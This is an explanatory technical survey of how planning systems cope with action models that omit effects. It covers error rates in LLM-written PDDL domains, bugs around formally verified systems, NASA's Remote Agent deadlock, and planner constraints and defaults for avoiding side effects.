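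Task-specific tools make it easier to work out R, though somebody still has to examine what each tool does and what the tools can do together. If the list includes run(c), the limits come from the account that runs the commands. If that account has no permission to change file a or stop the payroll program, those limits hold for every command the system could send, including ones the author never thought of.

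## How often do action models miss effects, and with what results?

The disk and payroll examples are made up, so they show how an action model can be wrong but not how often one is. Researchers have counted errors in planning domains, and their results depend on what they compare a domain with. Most compare it with an expert's corrections or an existing domain, and a few observe what happens when a system tries to use the plans.

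Some errors make a plan fail visibly, while others let it reach its goal but cause damage, as in the two-file disk example. Studies of planning domains mostly measure visible failures or count errors without examining their consequences.

### Domains that language models write

In 2023, GPT-4 could write a mostly correct planning domain. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had it write operators for 41 actions in three domains, the largest of which was about a one-armed household robot. The prompts described each action in words and mentioned some of its constraints. Graduate students who knew PDDL then corrected the operators.

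The action models received 59 corrections. The corrected models contained 433 parameters and literals (a literal is a predicate or its negation), or about seven for every correction. Three corrections concerned syntax, and the other 56 were factual, including missing preconditions and effects. Some corrections might never have changed a plan, since they could be as minor as removing an irrelevant precondition. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors on the same actions.

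One of GPT-4's mistakes resembles R1's failure to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. GPT-4's operator for picking up an object from a piece of furniture did not account for something being stacked on top of the object, even though GPT-4 had already created predicates that could express this for another action. In another case, a reviewer had to point out the omitted effect that the robot can no longer pick up a food item after mashing it.

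GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages from reviewers. But the reviewers had to notice each error first, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 could find its own omissions.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of writing on a larger scale, with 101 domains. Its descriptions explain what each predicate means and what each action is for, but deliberately leave out preconditions and effects, so the language model has to infer them, much as a human author does when starting from a general understanding of the task.

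Hu and colleagues checked by hand 101 domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after being given two example domains. Of these, 24 were correct, 12 had syntax errors, and 65 had semantic errors, meaning that they parsed but departed from the description or the reference domain. The 65 domains contained 91 semantic errors. By their percentages, 27 of these were deficient or incorrect preconditions and 26 were deficient or incorrect effects, so at most 26 of the 101 domains had faulty effects by this count. The number with missing effects could be smaller, because the category also includes wrong effects. Nine of the 91 errors were only differences in wording that would not affect a planner.

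An author given more information lists effects more accurately. Without example domains, Claude's score for effects rose from 45.0 to 64.8 when the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects in words. The score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the effects it listed overlap with those in the reference domain. Both scores were measured after three attempts to fix syntax errors. The higher score was still below 100 partly because 16% of the domains still did not parse, and partly because Claude failed to copy some stated facts correctly into PDDL. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) also lists incorrect effects as a common error in domain files that GPT models wrote.

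Asking a language model to review the domains helped little. In a preliminary experiment, Hu and colleagues had both human annotators and a language model look for semantic errors in domains that Claude had written. The language model caught 45% of the faulty domains, and 55% of its verdicts were right, barely better than guessing. Later work tries automatic repair, but *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) does not let repairs add new predicates, so they cannot add effects outside the domain's existing vocabulary.

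Language models have become much stronger since these experiments, so the best current ones probably have lower error rates. The reported rates measure disagreement with a reference or a reviewer. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues sorted the errors by whether they would stop a plan or let it do harm.

### Testing a domain by its plans

Two domains can list different effects and still permit the same plans. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, therefore compare plans instead of operators. For each test problem, a planner produces a set of plans P using a reference domain D and another set P′ using the generated domain D′. A validator then checks each set against the other domain:

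score = ½ × (share of P that is valid in D′ + share of P′ that is valid in D)

A generated domain that is too restrictive rejects plans that should work, which lowers the first share. The second share is low when the domain is too permissive, which can happen when a fact is left off a delete list, since later steps may then rely on a fact that is no longer true. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, recorded these two failures as separate classes.

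Oswald and colleagues tested eight domains with 20 runs each. Without feedback, gpt-5-mini averaged 54%, and 17 of its 160 runs were perfect. They then gave it feedback based on landmarks, which are sets of actions from which every valid plan must include at least one. When a plan from the generated domain included no action from one of these sets, the language model received a message and revised the domain. This raised the average to 71% and the number of perfect runs to 35. Combining landmark feedback, plan feedback and search produced at least one perfect domain for each of the eight. But identifying the perfect run required the reference domain, which somebody writing a new domain does not have.

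An average of the two shares may not show which way a domain is wrong. On a checkers domain, the smaller model gpt-5-nano averaged 50% when it received both kinds of feedback, with a standard error that rounds to zero. A domain would get this score if it accepted every correct plan but all its own plans failed in the reference domain. Reversing the two shares would give the same score, but that is less likely here because the plan feedback tests whether correct plans work in the generated domain.

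A generated domain can score 100% and still omit a side effect. Suppose the reference domain describes the disk on which deleting a file also removes its copy, the generated domain omits this effect, and every test problem requires only that certain files be gone. The generated domain then scores 100%, because every plan that is valid in one domain is valid in the other, including the plan that loses both files. Neither domain lets a plan delete a file twice or copy a deleted file, so once a plan deletes a file, no later step depends on whether its copy survives. A test problem that required a copy to survive would reveal the difference, but someone would have to think of writing it.

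The reference domain can also be incomplete. One of the eight domains, the blocks world, has no fluent for whether the arm can reach a block, so a language model that reproduced it exactly would score 100% with the same omission.

### Human authors and robots

There is much less evidence about the error rate of human authors to compare with these figures. Strobel and Kirsch (2020), in *MyPDDL*, call writing and maintaining planning problems "time-consuming and error prone". In their user test, people with syntax highlighting detected 36% more errors in a faulty domain file than people without it. This implies that readers without highlighting overlooked errors they could have found. The test did not measure how many errors authors make, and highlighting cannot mark an effect that is missing from the file.

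Hu and colleagues' collection of PDDL files does not give a rate of missed effects either. They kept 264 of 1,801 files from public repositories and planning competitions, but they removed duplicates and very long files as well as invalid ones. They checked the remaining files for syntax and general quality, not against the situations they describe. So the high error counts for language models are not evidence that people would do better on the same descriptions.

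*UniDomain* (2025) describes a robot system that builds a PDDL domain from recorded demonstrations and uses it to plan new tasks. In 53.4% of its planning failures, the vision component misplaced or misidentified an object, so the planner started from a false description. In 33.3%, the domain lacked an operator or predicate that the task needed. In the remaining 13.3%, the system misread the goal, for example by reversing the stacking order.

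In the terms of Lifschitz's theorem, the most common cause of failure was a false initial description, not an unsound operator, so missing effects do not explain most of these failures. These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often plans fail. They also leave out any task that the system completed while damaging something, because that task would count as a success.

### Errors in plans that succeed

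A missing effect may have no consequences until a plan depends on it. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a PDDL domain and revises it while exploring a simulated environment. About a third of 27 errors from failed trials with o3-mini were wrong preconditions or effects. In one, the operator for putting an object down did not require the agent to be holding it.

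According to the paper, many errors of this kind stay dormant and may surface later in execution, and successful trials contain them too. But the 27 errors all came from failed trials, so estimating how common dormant errors are would require a sample of successful trials. Even that sample would not show how many of the dormant errors had caused harm.

Guan and colleagues corrected GPT-4's domains and gave them to a standard planner, which found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks. The few failures came from mistranslated goals. But some of the valid household plans contained unconventional steps, such as placing a knife on a toaster when the knife was not in use. Nothing in the model ruled this out, so the plan counted as a success. Guan and colleagues did not count how many such steps there were or run the plans on a robot, and they assumed that the planner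 had a correct description of the initial state.

None of these studies of planning domains measures how often a plan reaches its goal while causing harm that the model omits. Yin and colleagues came closer by counting the tasks that agents completed unsafely in a household simulation. But those agents planned with a language model, so the result does not measure how often a symbolic planner's operators omit effects.

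To count plans that reach their goals but cause harm, researchers would need a record of the world with more detail than the planner's vocabulary can express. They could run many successful plans, compare the surroundings before and after, and look for changes the model did not predict. A simulator can help only if it represents more than the planner does.

### Bugs around verified software

Software with machine-checked proofs provides more detailed evidence on the consequences of false assumptions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each prototype runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data, and its proof concerns the protocol, the rules the servers follow to coordinate their copies.

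Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation and testing the programs under difficult conditions, such as duplicated network packets and failed disk operations. Eleven were in the "shim layer" (the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network) or in something that layer relied on.

| Where the bug was | Number | Consequences |
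|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | none found |
| Shim layer | 11 | 6 made servers crash or hang, 2 gave incorrect results, 3 could do both |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 could let an incorrect program pass, 1 prevented verification |
| Specification | 2 | both could let an incorrect program pass |

The search took more than eight months and specifically included looking for protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs, and many were in the protocols. This is good evidence that verification improved the part it covered.

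The shim layer is like a planner's action routines, because the proof assumes that it behaves in a certain way. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one call to receive data would return a client's whole request. When the operating system returned only part of it, the server crashed while interpreting the fragment. Chapar assumed a reliable network, but the network could deliver the same packet twice. An old update could then overwrite a newer one, and a client could see a reply to a message but not the message itself. In both cases, the real system could produce an outcome that the assumptions excluded, so the model was not an over-approximation.

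In another Verdi bug, the server erased the old snapshot of its state from disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two operations lost data. This failure happened between two states, and Lifschitz's theorem doesn't cover what happens there either.

One crash occurred in code generated automatically from the verified part. When a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of stack memory, which programs use to track unfinished function calls. The proof did not cover stack memory, so code that met the proof's standard of correctness could still crash the server. Running out of stack memory corresponds to an effect that a planner's vocabulary cannot express.

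Nine of the eleven bugs in the shim layer were visible because they made servers crash or hang. The other two only gave incorrect results, so they are closer to the case of the disk on which every command succeeds. In one, Verdi failed to open a snapshot file because of a temporary error, such as too many open files. It then treated the snapshot as missing and answered clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

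The specification bugs were harder to notice, because they did not make the existing servers misbehave. IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and did not understand the specified property to include the guarantee, and they added a comment to make this clear. Any application that relied on requests being carried out only once would still get incorrect results from the altered program. The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example clients, where an assertion could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just checked.

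Unlike the studies of planning domains, this one records both crashes and silent errors. Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs that could occur and did not measure how often they occurred in use, so their counts are not failure rates. The bugs were concentrated in the shim layer, tools and specifications partly because the search excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. But Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems. The tests they wrote for the boundary between verified and unverified code detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

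### The Remote Agent deadlock

NASA had a similar experience with a planning system in space. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* describes Remote Agent as model-based software that uses goals to command a spacecraft and helps it recover from faults. It controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during an experiment in May 1999.

Early in the development of the Remote Agent, a group at NASA checked part of the software with SPIN, a model checker, which searches the possible orders of events in a model of a program. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that this revealed five concurrency errors, which are errors in how simultaneous processes interact. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The group had to build the model by hand, simplifying and translating the original program, and the model covered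 only the services that managed parallel processes.

Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft successfully for nearly a day. According to SpaceDaily, the first sign of trouble was that it did not shut down the ion engine when expected. The component that issued commands had stopped, although other parts of the software were still running. The spacecraft was safe, and the team halted the experiment from the ground that afternoon.

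The cause was a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another and none can continue. One of the five errors that model checking had found was of the same kind, but in a different part of the software. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a release from JPL, which ran the mission, attributes the deadlock to timing when two parts of the program exchanged information. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock.

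If those runs had been independent trials under flight conditions, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the bug had less than about a 0.1% chance of appearing in each run. The bug appeared on the first attempt in space, which suggests that the timing there differed from the tests, though bad luck is also possible.

In this visible failure, the engine kept running because the shutdown command never reached it. A missing effect in the planner's model was not the cause, and the model's operator for shutting down the engine could have been entirely correct. The team judged it safe to finish the experiment without repairing the software first. By 21 May, Remote Agent had met all its objectives.

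## Can a planner avoid the side effects that its model does describe?

Even if a model has a fluent for everything that matters and every operator lists all its effects, a planner can still cause damage, because it accepts any plan that reaches the goal. In the PDDL manual's briefcase problem, the planner can predict that moving the briefcase also moves the paycheck inside it. If the goal doesn't mention the paycheck, nothing requires the planner to take it out first. The planner needs further instruction about what to leave alone.

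### Two constraints with different priorities

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed two such instructions. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over obeying orders. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steam roller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a "softbot" (a software robot) that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without first backing them up to tape.

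They considered giving the agent a utility function that ranks every state of the world. The agent would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They preferred a planner that can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint, so they kept the constraint language simple.

Their stricter instruction is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence in the model's vocabulary. It forbids the agent to make C false. For the softbot, they write:

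dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Here, deleting f makes isa(f, file) false, so the sentence requires each file to exist or to have a copy on tape. This is the same invariant as in the two-file disk example, written with different names.

The exact definition compares every later state with the first one. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the plan's j-th action. A plan with n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following holds for every j from 1 to n and for every substitution θ of objects for the variables in C:

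if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". The agent must not create new violations of C, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. Weld and Etzioni imagine a constraint that keeps a user's files unreadable to others. If one is already readable, the agent may leave it that way. An ordinary invariant would be false in the initial state in that case, so it would rule out every plan. The definition also doesn't protect temporary files that the agent creates, since they did not exist at the start.

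Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because a plan that changes nothing satisfies all of them. Together, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) forbid any change to P. Weld and Etzioni say that the single constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is legal and does the same, but taken literally, their definition means the constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start.

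Many changes do no harm if the agent reverses them afterwards. For these, Weld and Etzioni define restore(C). The constraint restore(compressed(f)) lets the softbot uncompress old mail files to search them, provided that it compresses them again. A plan for goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final state counts, and the last clause excuses any change that the goal itself requires.

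A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's goal, while a restore constraint yields to it. Weld and Etzioni reserve dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them, so the softbot should refuse a request to free space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files. They treat restore as a background preference for tidiness, so if the only way to carry out a command leaves one file uncompressed, the softbot should still carry it out.

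### Checking an action before adding it

Their planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its subgoals. Before it adds an action, it computes violation(E, C) for each of the action's effects E and each constraint dont-disturb(C). The result is the condition under which E makes C false. For example, if E makes P false and C is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because C then fails exactly when Q is false. A result of "false" means E cannot break the constraint, and "true" means it always does.

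The Unix command `rm paper.tex` deletes a file, so its effect is `¬isa(paper.tex, file)`. Under the tape constraint, the test returns `¬written.to.tape(paper.tex)`. If a test returns anything except "false", the planner can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the planner does | Is it available for rm paper.tex? |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | adds the action because the effect was already true at the start | no, because the file exists at the start |
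| Confront | adds the action and prevents the condition that triggers the effect | no, because rm deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | adds the action and ensures that the violation condition is false afterwards | yes, by archiving the file first |
| Refuse | leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal | yes |

The briefcase problem shows how confronting works. Moving the briefcase takes the paycheck away from home only if the paycheck is inside. Under the constraint dont-disturb(at(paycheck, home)), the planner can add the move along with a new subgoal that the paycheck not be in the briefcase when the move happens.

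To avoid a violation, the planner uses regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a condition to be true after it. The description of rm doesn't mention tape, so by the persistence rule, paper.tex is on tape after the command if it was on tape before. The planner therefore adds archiving the file as a subgoal.

On the two-file disk, the precondition copied(f) on delete(f) provides this protection. With dont-disturb, the model's author can omit that precondition. The planner adds the requirement where a constraint makes it necessary, so users with different constraints can share one model.

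Each call to the test takes O(ec) time if the constraint is in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of "or"s), where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. Testing an action with ten effects against a hundred constraints of two literals each takes about 2,000 elementary steps. Refusing an action takes constant time, and disavowing an effect takes time proportional to the size of the initial state.

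These bounds apply to checking one action. Weld and Etzioni find it harder to estimate how many partial plans the planner must examine. Refusing actions can speed up the search by leaving fewer branches to explore, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner deals with restore constraints in a second phase. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring tidiness. Then it applies the violation test for restore constraints to each of the plan's effects and adds a clean-up goal for each initially true condition that the plan disturbs. Cleaning can make a new mess, such as crumbs falling from a countertop onto a clean floor, so the planner also tests each clean-up action. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

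This procedure can miss a tidy plan. Suppose two actions would achieve the user's goal, and only one leaves a mess that nobody can clean up. The first phase may pick that one, and the second phase does not reconsider the choice. Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

The choice of constraint matters because of the order of the phases. If the user had written restore instead of dont-disturb for the LaTeX files, the softbot might have deleted them even when it could have freed the space another way. In the second phase, it would have found no action that brings a deleted file back and would have dropped the clean-up goal.

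Weld and Etzioni also consider agents that stop people from harming themselves, or that tidy up after them. An agent with no record of what its users are trying to do might put things away while the users are still working. In a complex world, an agent might check for danger so constantly that it neglects useful work.

### The assumption that every effect is on the list

The safety result assumes, as classical planning usually does, that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that only the agent changes the world, and that actions have predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni also exclude rules for deriving indirect effects, to avoid the ramification problem. Instead, they require action descriptions to "explicitly enumerate changes to every predicate that is affected". In a footnote, they call this requirement unpalatable but standard in the planning literature.

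Together, these premises do the same work as those of Lifschitz's theorem, so a plan that passes the test keeps C true in the world. If an action description omits an effect, the planner has established only a result about M₀, …, Mₙ, the descriptions it computes:

if M₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Mⱼ ⊨ Cθ

In other words, no *listed* effect makes C false. The planner applies the violation test to an operator's listed effects, so it never tests an omitted one.

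An omitted effect can also make the planner's response to a detected threat fail. Suppose a synchronisation program mirrors deletions in the archive, as in the two-file disk example, and the description of rm leaves this out. When the softbot considers rm paper.tex, the test correctly finds that deleting the file threatens the constraint. The planner evades the threat by archiving paper.tex first, because regression through the incomplete description implies that the copy will survive. Running the command then removes both the file and its copy, whereas refusing to run it would have saved the file.

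### Forbidding states outright

A user can also specify states that a plan must never enter. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study this approach in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*. An avoid condition is a formula φ that must be false in the initial state and after every action. For the two-file disk, φ would be "some file neither exists nor has a copy". Unlike dont-disturb, an avoid condition does not adjust to the initial state, so no plan complies if a file is already lost.

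The obvious method adds ¬φ to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. In Steinmetz and colleagues' experiments, with 30 minutes per run, a planner using this method solved 43 of the 573 problems that had a compliant plan. Leaving the actions unchanged and discarding every state in which φ holds solved 271. The first method did worse partly because the planner's standard way of rewriting the longer preconditions can make them grow exponentially.

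A planner that discards bad states only as they come up can still waste time exploring states from which every route to the goal passes through φ. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore try to recognise such states early. This helped only a little on the solvable problems, of which the best version solved 279. It helped more on 290 problems with no compliant plan. Discarding bad states as they came up proved that no such plan existed for 83 of them, and the best early-recognition method proved it for 139. Such a proof lets a system decline a request for a definite reason instead of running out of time. However, many of the benchmarks forbid artificial combinations of roads, so the gain may differ for conditions that describe real hazards.

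### What other agents can still do

Avoid conditions and dont-disturb both require someone to write down what the agent must protect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) looks for defaults that would also cover things a user forgot to mention.

A simple default is to change as little as possible. A fluent side effect is a fluent whose value differs between the start and the end of the plan, although the goal does not require the new value. A fluent-preserving plan has the fewest such changes of any plan that reaches the goal. This default treats all such changes alike, whether or not anyone minds them.

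Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is bad often depends on which people and machines it affects. A robot that is still holding a screwdriver when it finishes its work causes trouble only for others who need the screwdriver. They therefore consider what others can do after the plan ends, such as when one roommate cooks and another uses the kitchen next.

A plan has a "goal side effect" if another agent could have reached some goal at the start but can no longer reach it by any means. It has a "policy side effect" if the agent can no longer reach the goal with the policy it intended to use. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have worked at the start. The reverse is not true, since the agent may have another way to reach the goal.

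To compare plans, someone supplies a set H of pairs, each consisting of a goal Ĝ and an agent i that might pursue it, and a weight w for each pair. If π is the plan and s is the state it leads to, then:

score(π) = sum of w(Ĝ, i) over all pairs in H where i cannot reach Ĝ from s

A goal-preserving plan minimises the score, and a policy-preserving plan minimises the same kind of sum over pairs of goals and policies. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will be i with goal Ĝ, a goal-preserving plan maximises the probability that this agent can still reach its goal.

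In their wildlife example, the truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, which may interfere with three goals. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three oily cells. The table compares its direct route with a plan that includes cleaning, with every weight set to 1.

| Goal | After the direct route | After the plan with cleaning |
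|---|---|---|
| Beaver reaches the tree | impossible | possible by the intended path |
| Beaver reaches the wood | impossible | impossible |
| Raccoon reaches the fountain | impossible | possible, but only by another path |
| Goal side effects | 3 | 1 |
| Policy side effects | 3 | 2 |

### Turning side effects into costs

Existing planners can already minimise the total cost of a plan, so Klassen and colleagues rewrite each problem to make side effects cost something.

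In the fluent-preserving version, the truck's ordinary actions carry no penalty. Once the truck has reached its goal, the planner executes an "end" action, after which the ordinary actions are no longer available. It must then record whether each fluent outside the goal has changed, with a penalty of 1 for each one that has. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty therefore contains a plan for the truck with as few side effects as possible.

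The policy-preserving version charges for spoiled plans instead of changed fluents. Suppose the beaver is in cell 1 and intends to move to cell 2 and then to the tree in cell 3, and a move requires the next cell to be free of oil. Regression gives the conditions under which the rest of the beaver's plan still works:

- With no moves left, the beaver must be in cell 3.
- With one move left, it must be in cell 2, and cell 3 must be clean.
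- With two moves left, it must be in cell 1, and cells 2 and 3 must be clean.

The planner can mark off the beaver's plan without penalty if one of these conditions holds when the truck has finished. None of them holds if the truck has left oil in cell 2, so the planner then incurs a penalty equal to the weight of that goal.

To find a goal-preserving plan, the planner must also solve the beaver's problem, because it has to find out whether the beaver can reach the tree by any path. After the truck reaches the factory, a special action stores a copy of the state. The planner then uses the beaver's actions to try to reach the tree. It then resets the state to the stored copy and does the same for the next pair in H. It is penalized by the weight of any goal it does not reach.

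Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the three rewritings are correct. They show how to convert any plan for the original problem into a plan for the rewritten problem that costs no more than the original plan's side-effect score. They also show how to convert any plan for the rewritten problem back into one whose side-effect score is no more than the rewritten plan's cost. The lowest cost in the rewritten problem therefore equals the lowest side-effect score in the original.

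### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tried the three methods on the wildlife problem and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains, in which the agents were aircraft, hoists or robots that paint floor tiles. The table below adds up their results for the ten distinct problems. A dash marks a number they did not report.

| Kind of plan | Fluent side effects | Policies spoiled, out of 52 | Goals made unreachable, out of 27 |
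|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | – | 11 | – |
| Goal-preserving | – | – | 1 |

Minimising change was a poor way to protect others' goals. On the wildlife problem, it reduced the number of fluent side effects from 17 to 13, but the animals still could not reach any of their three goals. On one of the floor-painting problems, it cut them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. A count of fluents gives a cell on an animal's only path the same weight as a cell no animal needs.

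The goal-preserving planner left only one goal unreachable, but it was given a list of the goals to protect. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot protecting those goals could disrupt the environment further and block unlisted ones. Their results also don't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, because they tested only ten problems, from domains they selected because agents can get in one another's way. Even in those domains, the standard plans made goals unreachable in only three of the ten problems.

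Standard planning took about half a second per problem, while the methods that avoid side effects took about 5 to 164 seconds, not counting the time to rewrite the problem. Goal-preserving plans usually took longest to find because the planner has to solve the other agents' problems too.

### Weighing disruption against effort

Since ordinary actions are free in all three rewritings, a planner may take any number of extra steps to avoid one side effect. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, combine both concerns. They define a plan's disruption D(π) as the number of fluents that differ between the initial and final states, including those the goal asks to change. Their planner minimises

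cost(π) + ω × D(π)

where the user chooses the weight ω.

In their example, a truck at C must take a green package from C to A and a blue one from B to C. Two plans have the lowest cost. If the truck fetches the blue package first, it ends at A, and six fluents have changed. If it delivers the green package first, it ends back at C, and only four have changed. Returning to C is useful if C is the truck's depot.

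Pozanco and colleagues give two ways of rewriting the problem. The exact one, like the fluent-preserving method, checks all the fluents at the end, so it can't guide the search toward less disruptive plans along the way. The other adds a penalty as soon as an action removes a fact that was true at the start or adds one that was false. This can guide the search earlier, but the penalty remains even if a later action undoes the change, as when the truck returns to C. If loading a package replaces its location with the fact that it is in the truck, the two plans get penalties of 10 and 9 instead of 6 and 4. The total penalty is never less than the true disruption. Pozanco and colleagues report that planners can solve the rewritten problems in practice and find plans that balance the two aims.

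### Larger vocabularies

Until recently, few planning models described side effects that these methods could avoid. Klassen and colleagues observe that people usually write a planning domain by hand for a particular task, often without the symbols to express its side effects. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, they argue that this may change as programs learn general-purpose models from data. A household model with thousands of fluents might well include one for whether a vase is broken, even if the user only wants the robot to fetch a cup. The planner could then predict which plans would break the vase and avoid them.

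The same development makes users more likely to leave something out of the goal. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about the part of the world it describes, but someone who gives goals to a learned model may never consider that the robot could break a vase, or may not know that the model has a fluent for the vase. They may also expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would. A default such as minimising change can help in all these cases, because it doesn't depend on the user having thought of the vase. It doesn't help if the model has no fluent for the vase or wrongly predicts that the vase will survive.

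A larger vocabulary may supply the missing fluent, but it also makes simple defaults, such as changing as few fluents as possible, less reliable. If one route breaks a vase and another leaves three doors open, a planner using that default breaks the vase, because this changes one fluent instead of three. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving important fluents more weight, but they expect that users of learned models won't know which fluents the model contains. Protecting other agents' goals avoids this counting problem, and Klassen and colleagues suggest that a system could learn those goals from data.

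Planning also takes longer on larger problems. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one storage problem, adding only objects irrelevant to the task, the total time to produce a fluent-preserving plan rose from about 8 seconds to 213. They attribute much of the increase to a simple implementation that writes out every action for every combination of objects, so better software may reduce it.

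Errors in a learned model are a more serious difficulty, because a planner that minimises predicted side effects will favour operators that omit some of their effects. Suppose two commands can free the same amount of space. One changes three other fluents, and its operator lists all three. The other changes ten, but its operator lists only one. The planner will always choose the second, more harmful command, whereas a random choice would select it half the time.

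A person who knows about effects missing from the model can sometimes correct this choice. Klassen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a planner produces a varied set of plans and the user picks one. A user who knows what the second command does can reject every plan that contains it, even if the model has no fluents for the damage. But the user has to do this for every task, and it works only if they know about the effect and notice the command in the plan.

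## Can missing effects be allowed for in advance or learned?

A user who knows that a command does more than its operator lists can reject plans one at a time, but adding the suspected effect to the model once takes less vigilance. Suppose a modeller suspects that a file synchronisation program mirrors deletions. An over-approximation would allow for both possibilities, but it would treat mirroring the same way whether it was unlikely or nearly certain. If the modeller assigns mirroring a probability, a planner can compare plans by how likely they are to work.

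### Marking effects that might exist

*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) presents planners for models in which the modeler has marked extra preconditions that an operator might need and extra fluents that it might add or delete. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives the definitions. The modeler can give each mark a weight between 0 and 1, which is an estimate of the probability that the marked precondition or effect is real. The default weight is 1/2.

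Since each of K marks is either real or not, there are 2ᴷ candidate models, and the method assumes that the true model is among them. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the candidates in which it works:

R(π) = sum of Pr(Dᵢ) over all candidate models Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal

Three independent marks, each with weight 0.1, give eight candidate models. If any real mark makes the plan fail, the plan works only in the model where no mark is real, so its robustness is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the author left out the weights, its robustness would come out as 0.5³, or 0.125.

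In an example from the 2011 paper, the second action of a two-step plan can make up for a failure of the first. The first action achieves the goal but may need a fact that is false at the start. The second action may achieve the goal too. A third mark, for a fact that the second action may delete, doesn't affect whether the plan succeeds. The plan fails only if the first action needs the missing fact and the second doesn't achieve the goal. That happens in two of the eight candidate models, so with equal weights the robustness is 0.75. If the model's author thinks the first action needs the fact with probability 0.9, the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.5 and the robustness drops to 0.55.

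The measure depends only on whether a plan reaches its goal. To cover side effects, it has to be adapted to count the candidate models in which an invariant holds after every step. Suppose that, in the two-file disk example, a single mark with weight 0.1 records the possible side effect that delete(f) also makes copied(f) false. The plan copy(b), delete(a), delete(b) removes both files in both candidate models, so its robustness in the original sense is 1. The invariant holds after every step only in the candidate without the synchronisation program, so the plan's robustness in the adapted sense is 0.9. A planner that maximised the original measure would not prefer a safer plan, because this one already has the highest possible score.

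### What the weights assume

The 0.729 figure depends on the three marked omissions being independent. If one program causes all three, either all of them are real or none are, and the robustness is 0.9. If at most one can be real, the robustness is 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues assume independence because the model's author would need to know much more to describe the dependencies.

The assumption can cause large errors when there are many objects. For a plan that deletes a hundred copied files, one mark on the schema delete(f) gives an adapted robustness of 0.9, while a hundred independent marks, one per file, give 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The single mark is right here because the synchronisation program is either running or not.

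An effect that nobody knows about also differs from one that happens by chance. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot whose gripper may have an internal fault that makes every attempt to lift a heavy ball fail. If each attempt instead failed independently with probability 0.1, three attempts would all fail one time in a thousand. With a 10% chance of a permanent fault, three attempts all fail as often as a single attempt does, so repeating the action doesn't help. To make the plan more robust, a planner has to find another way of doing the job.

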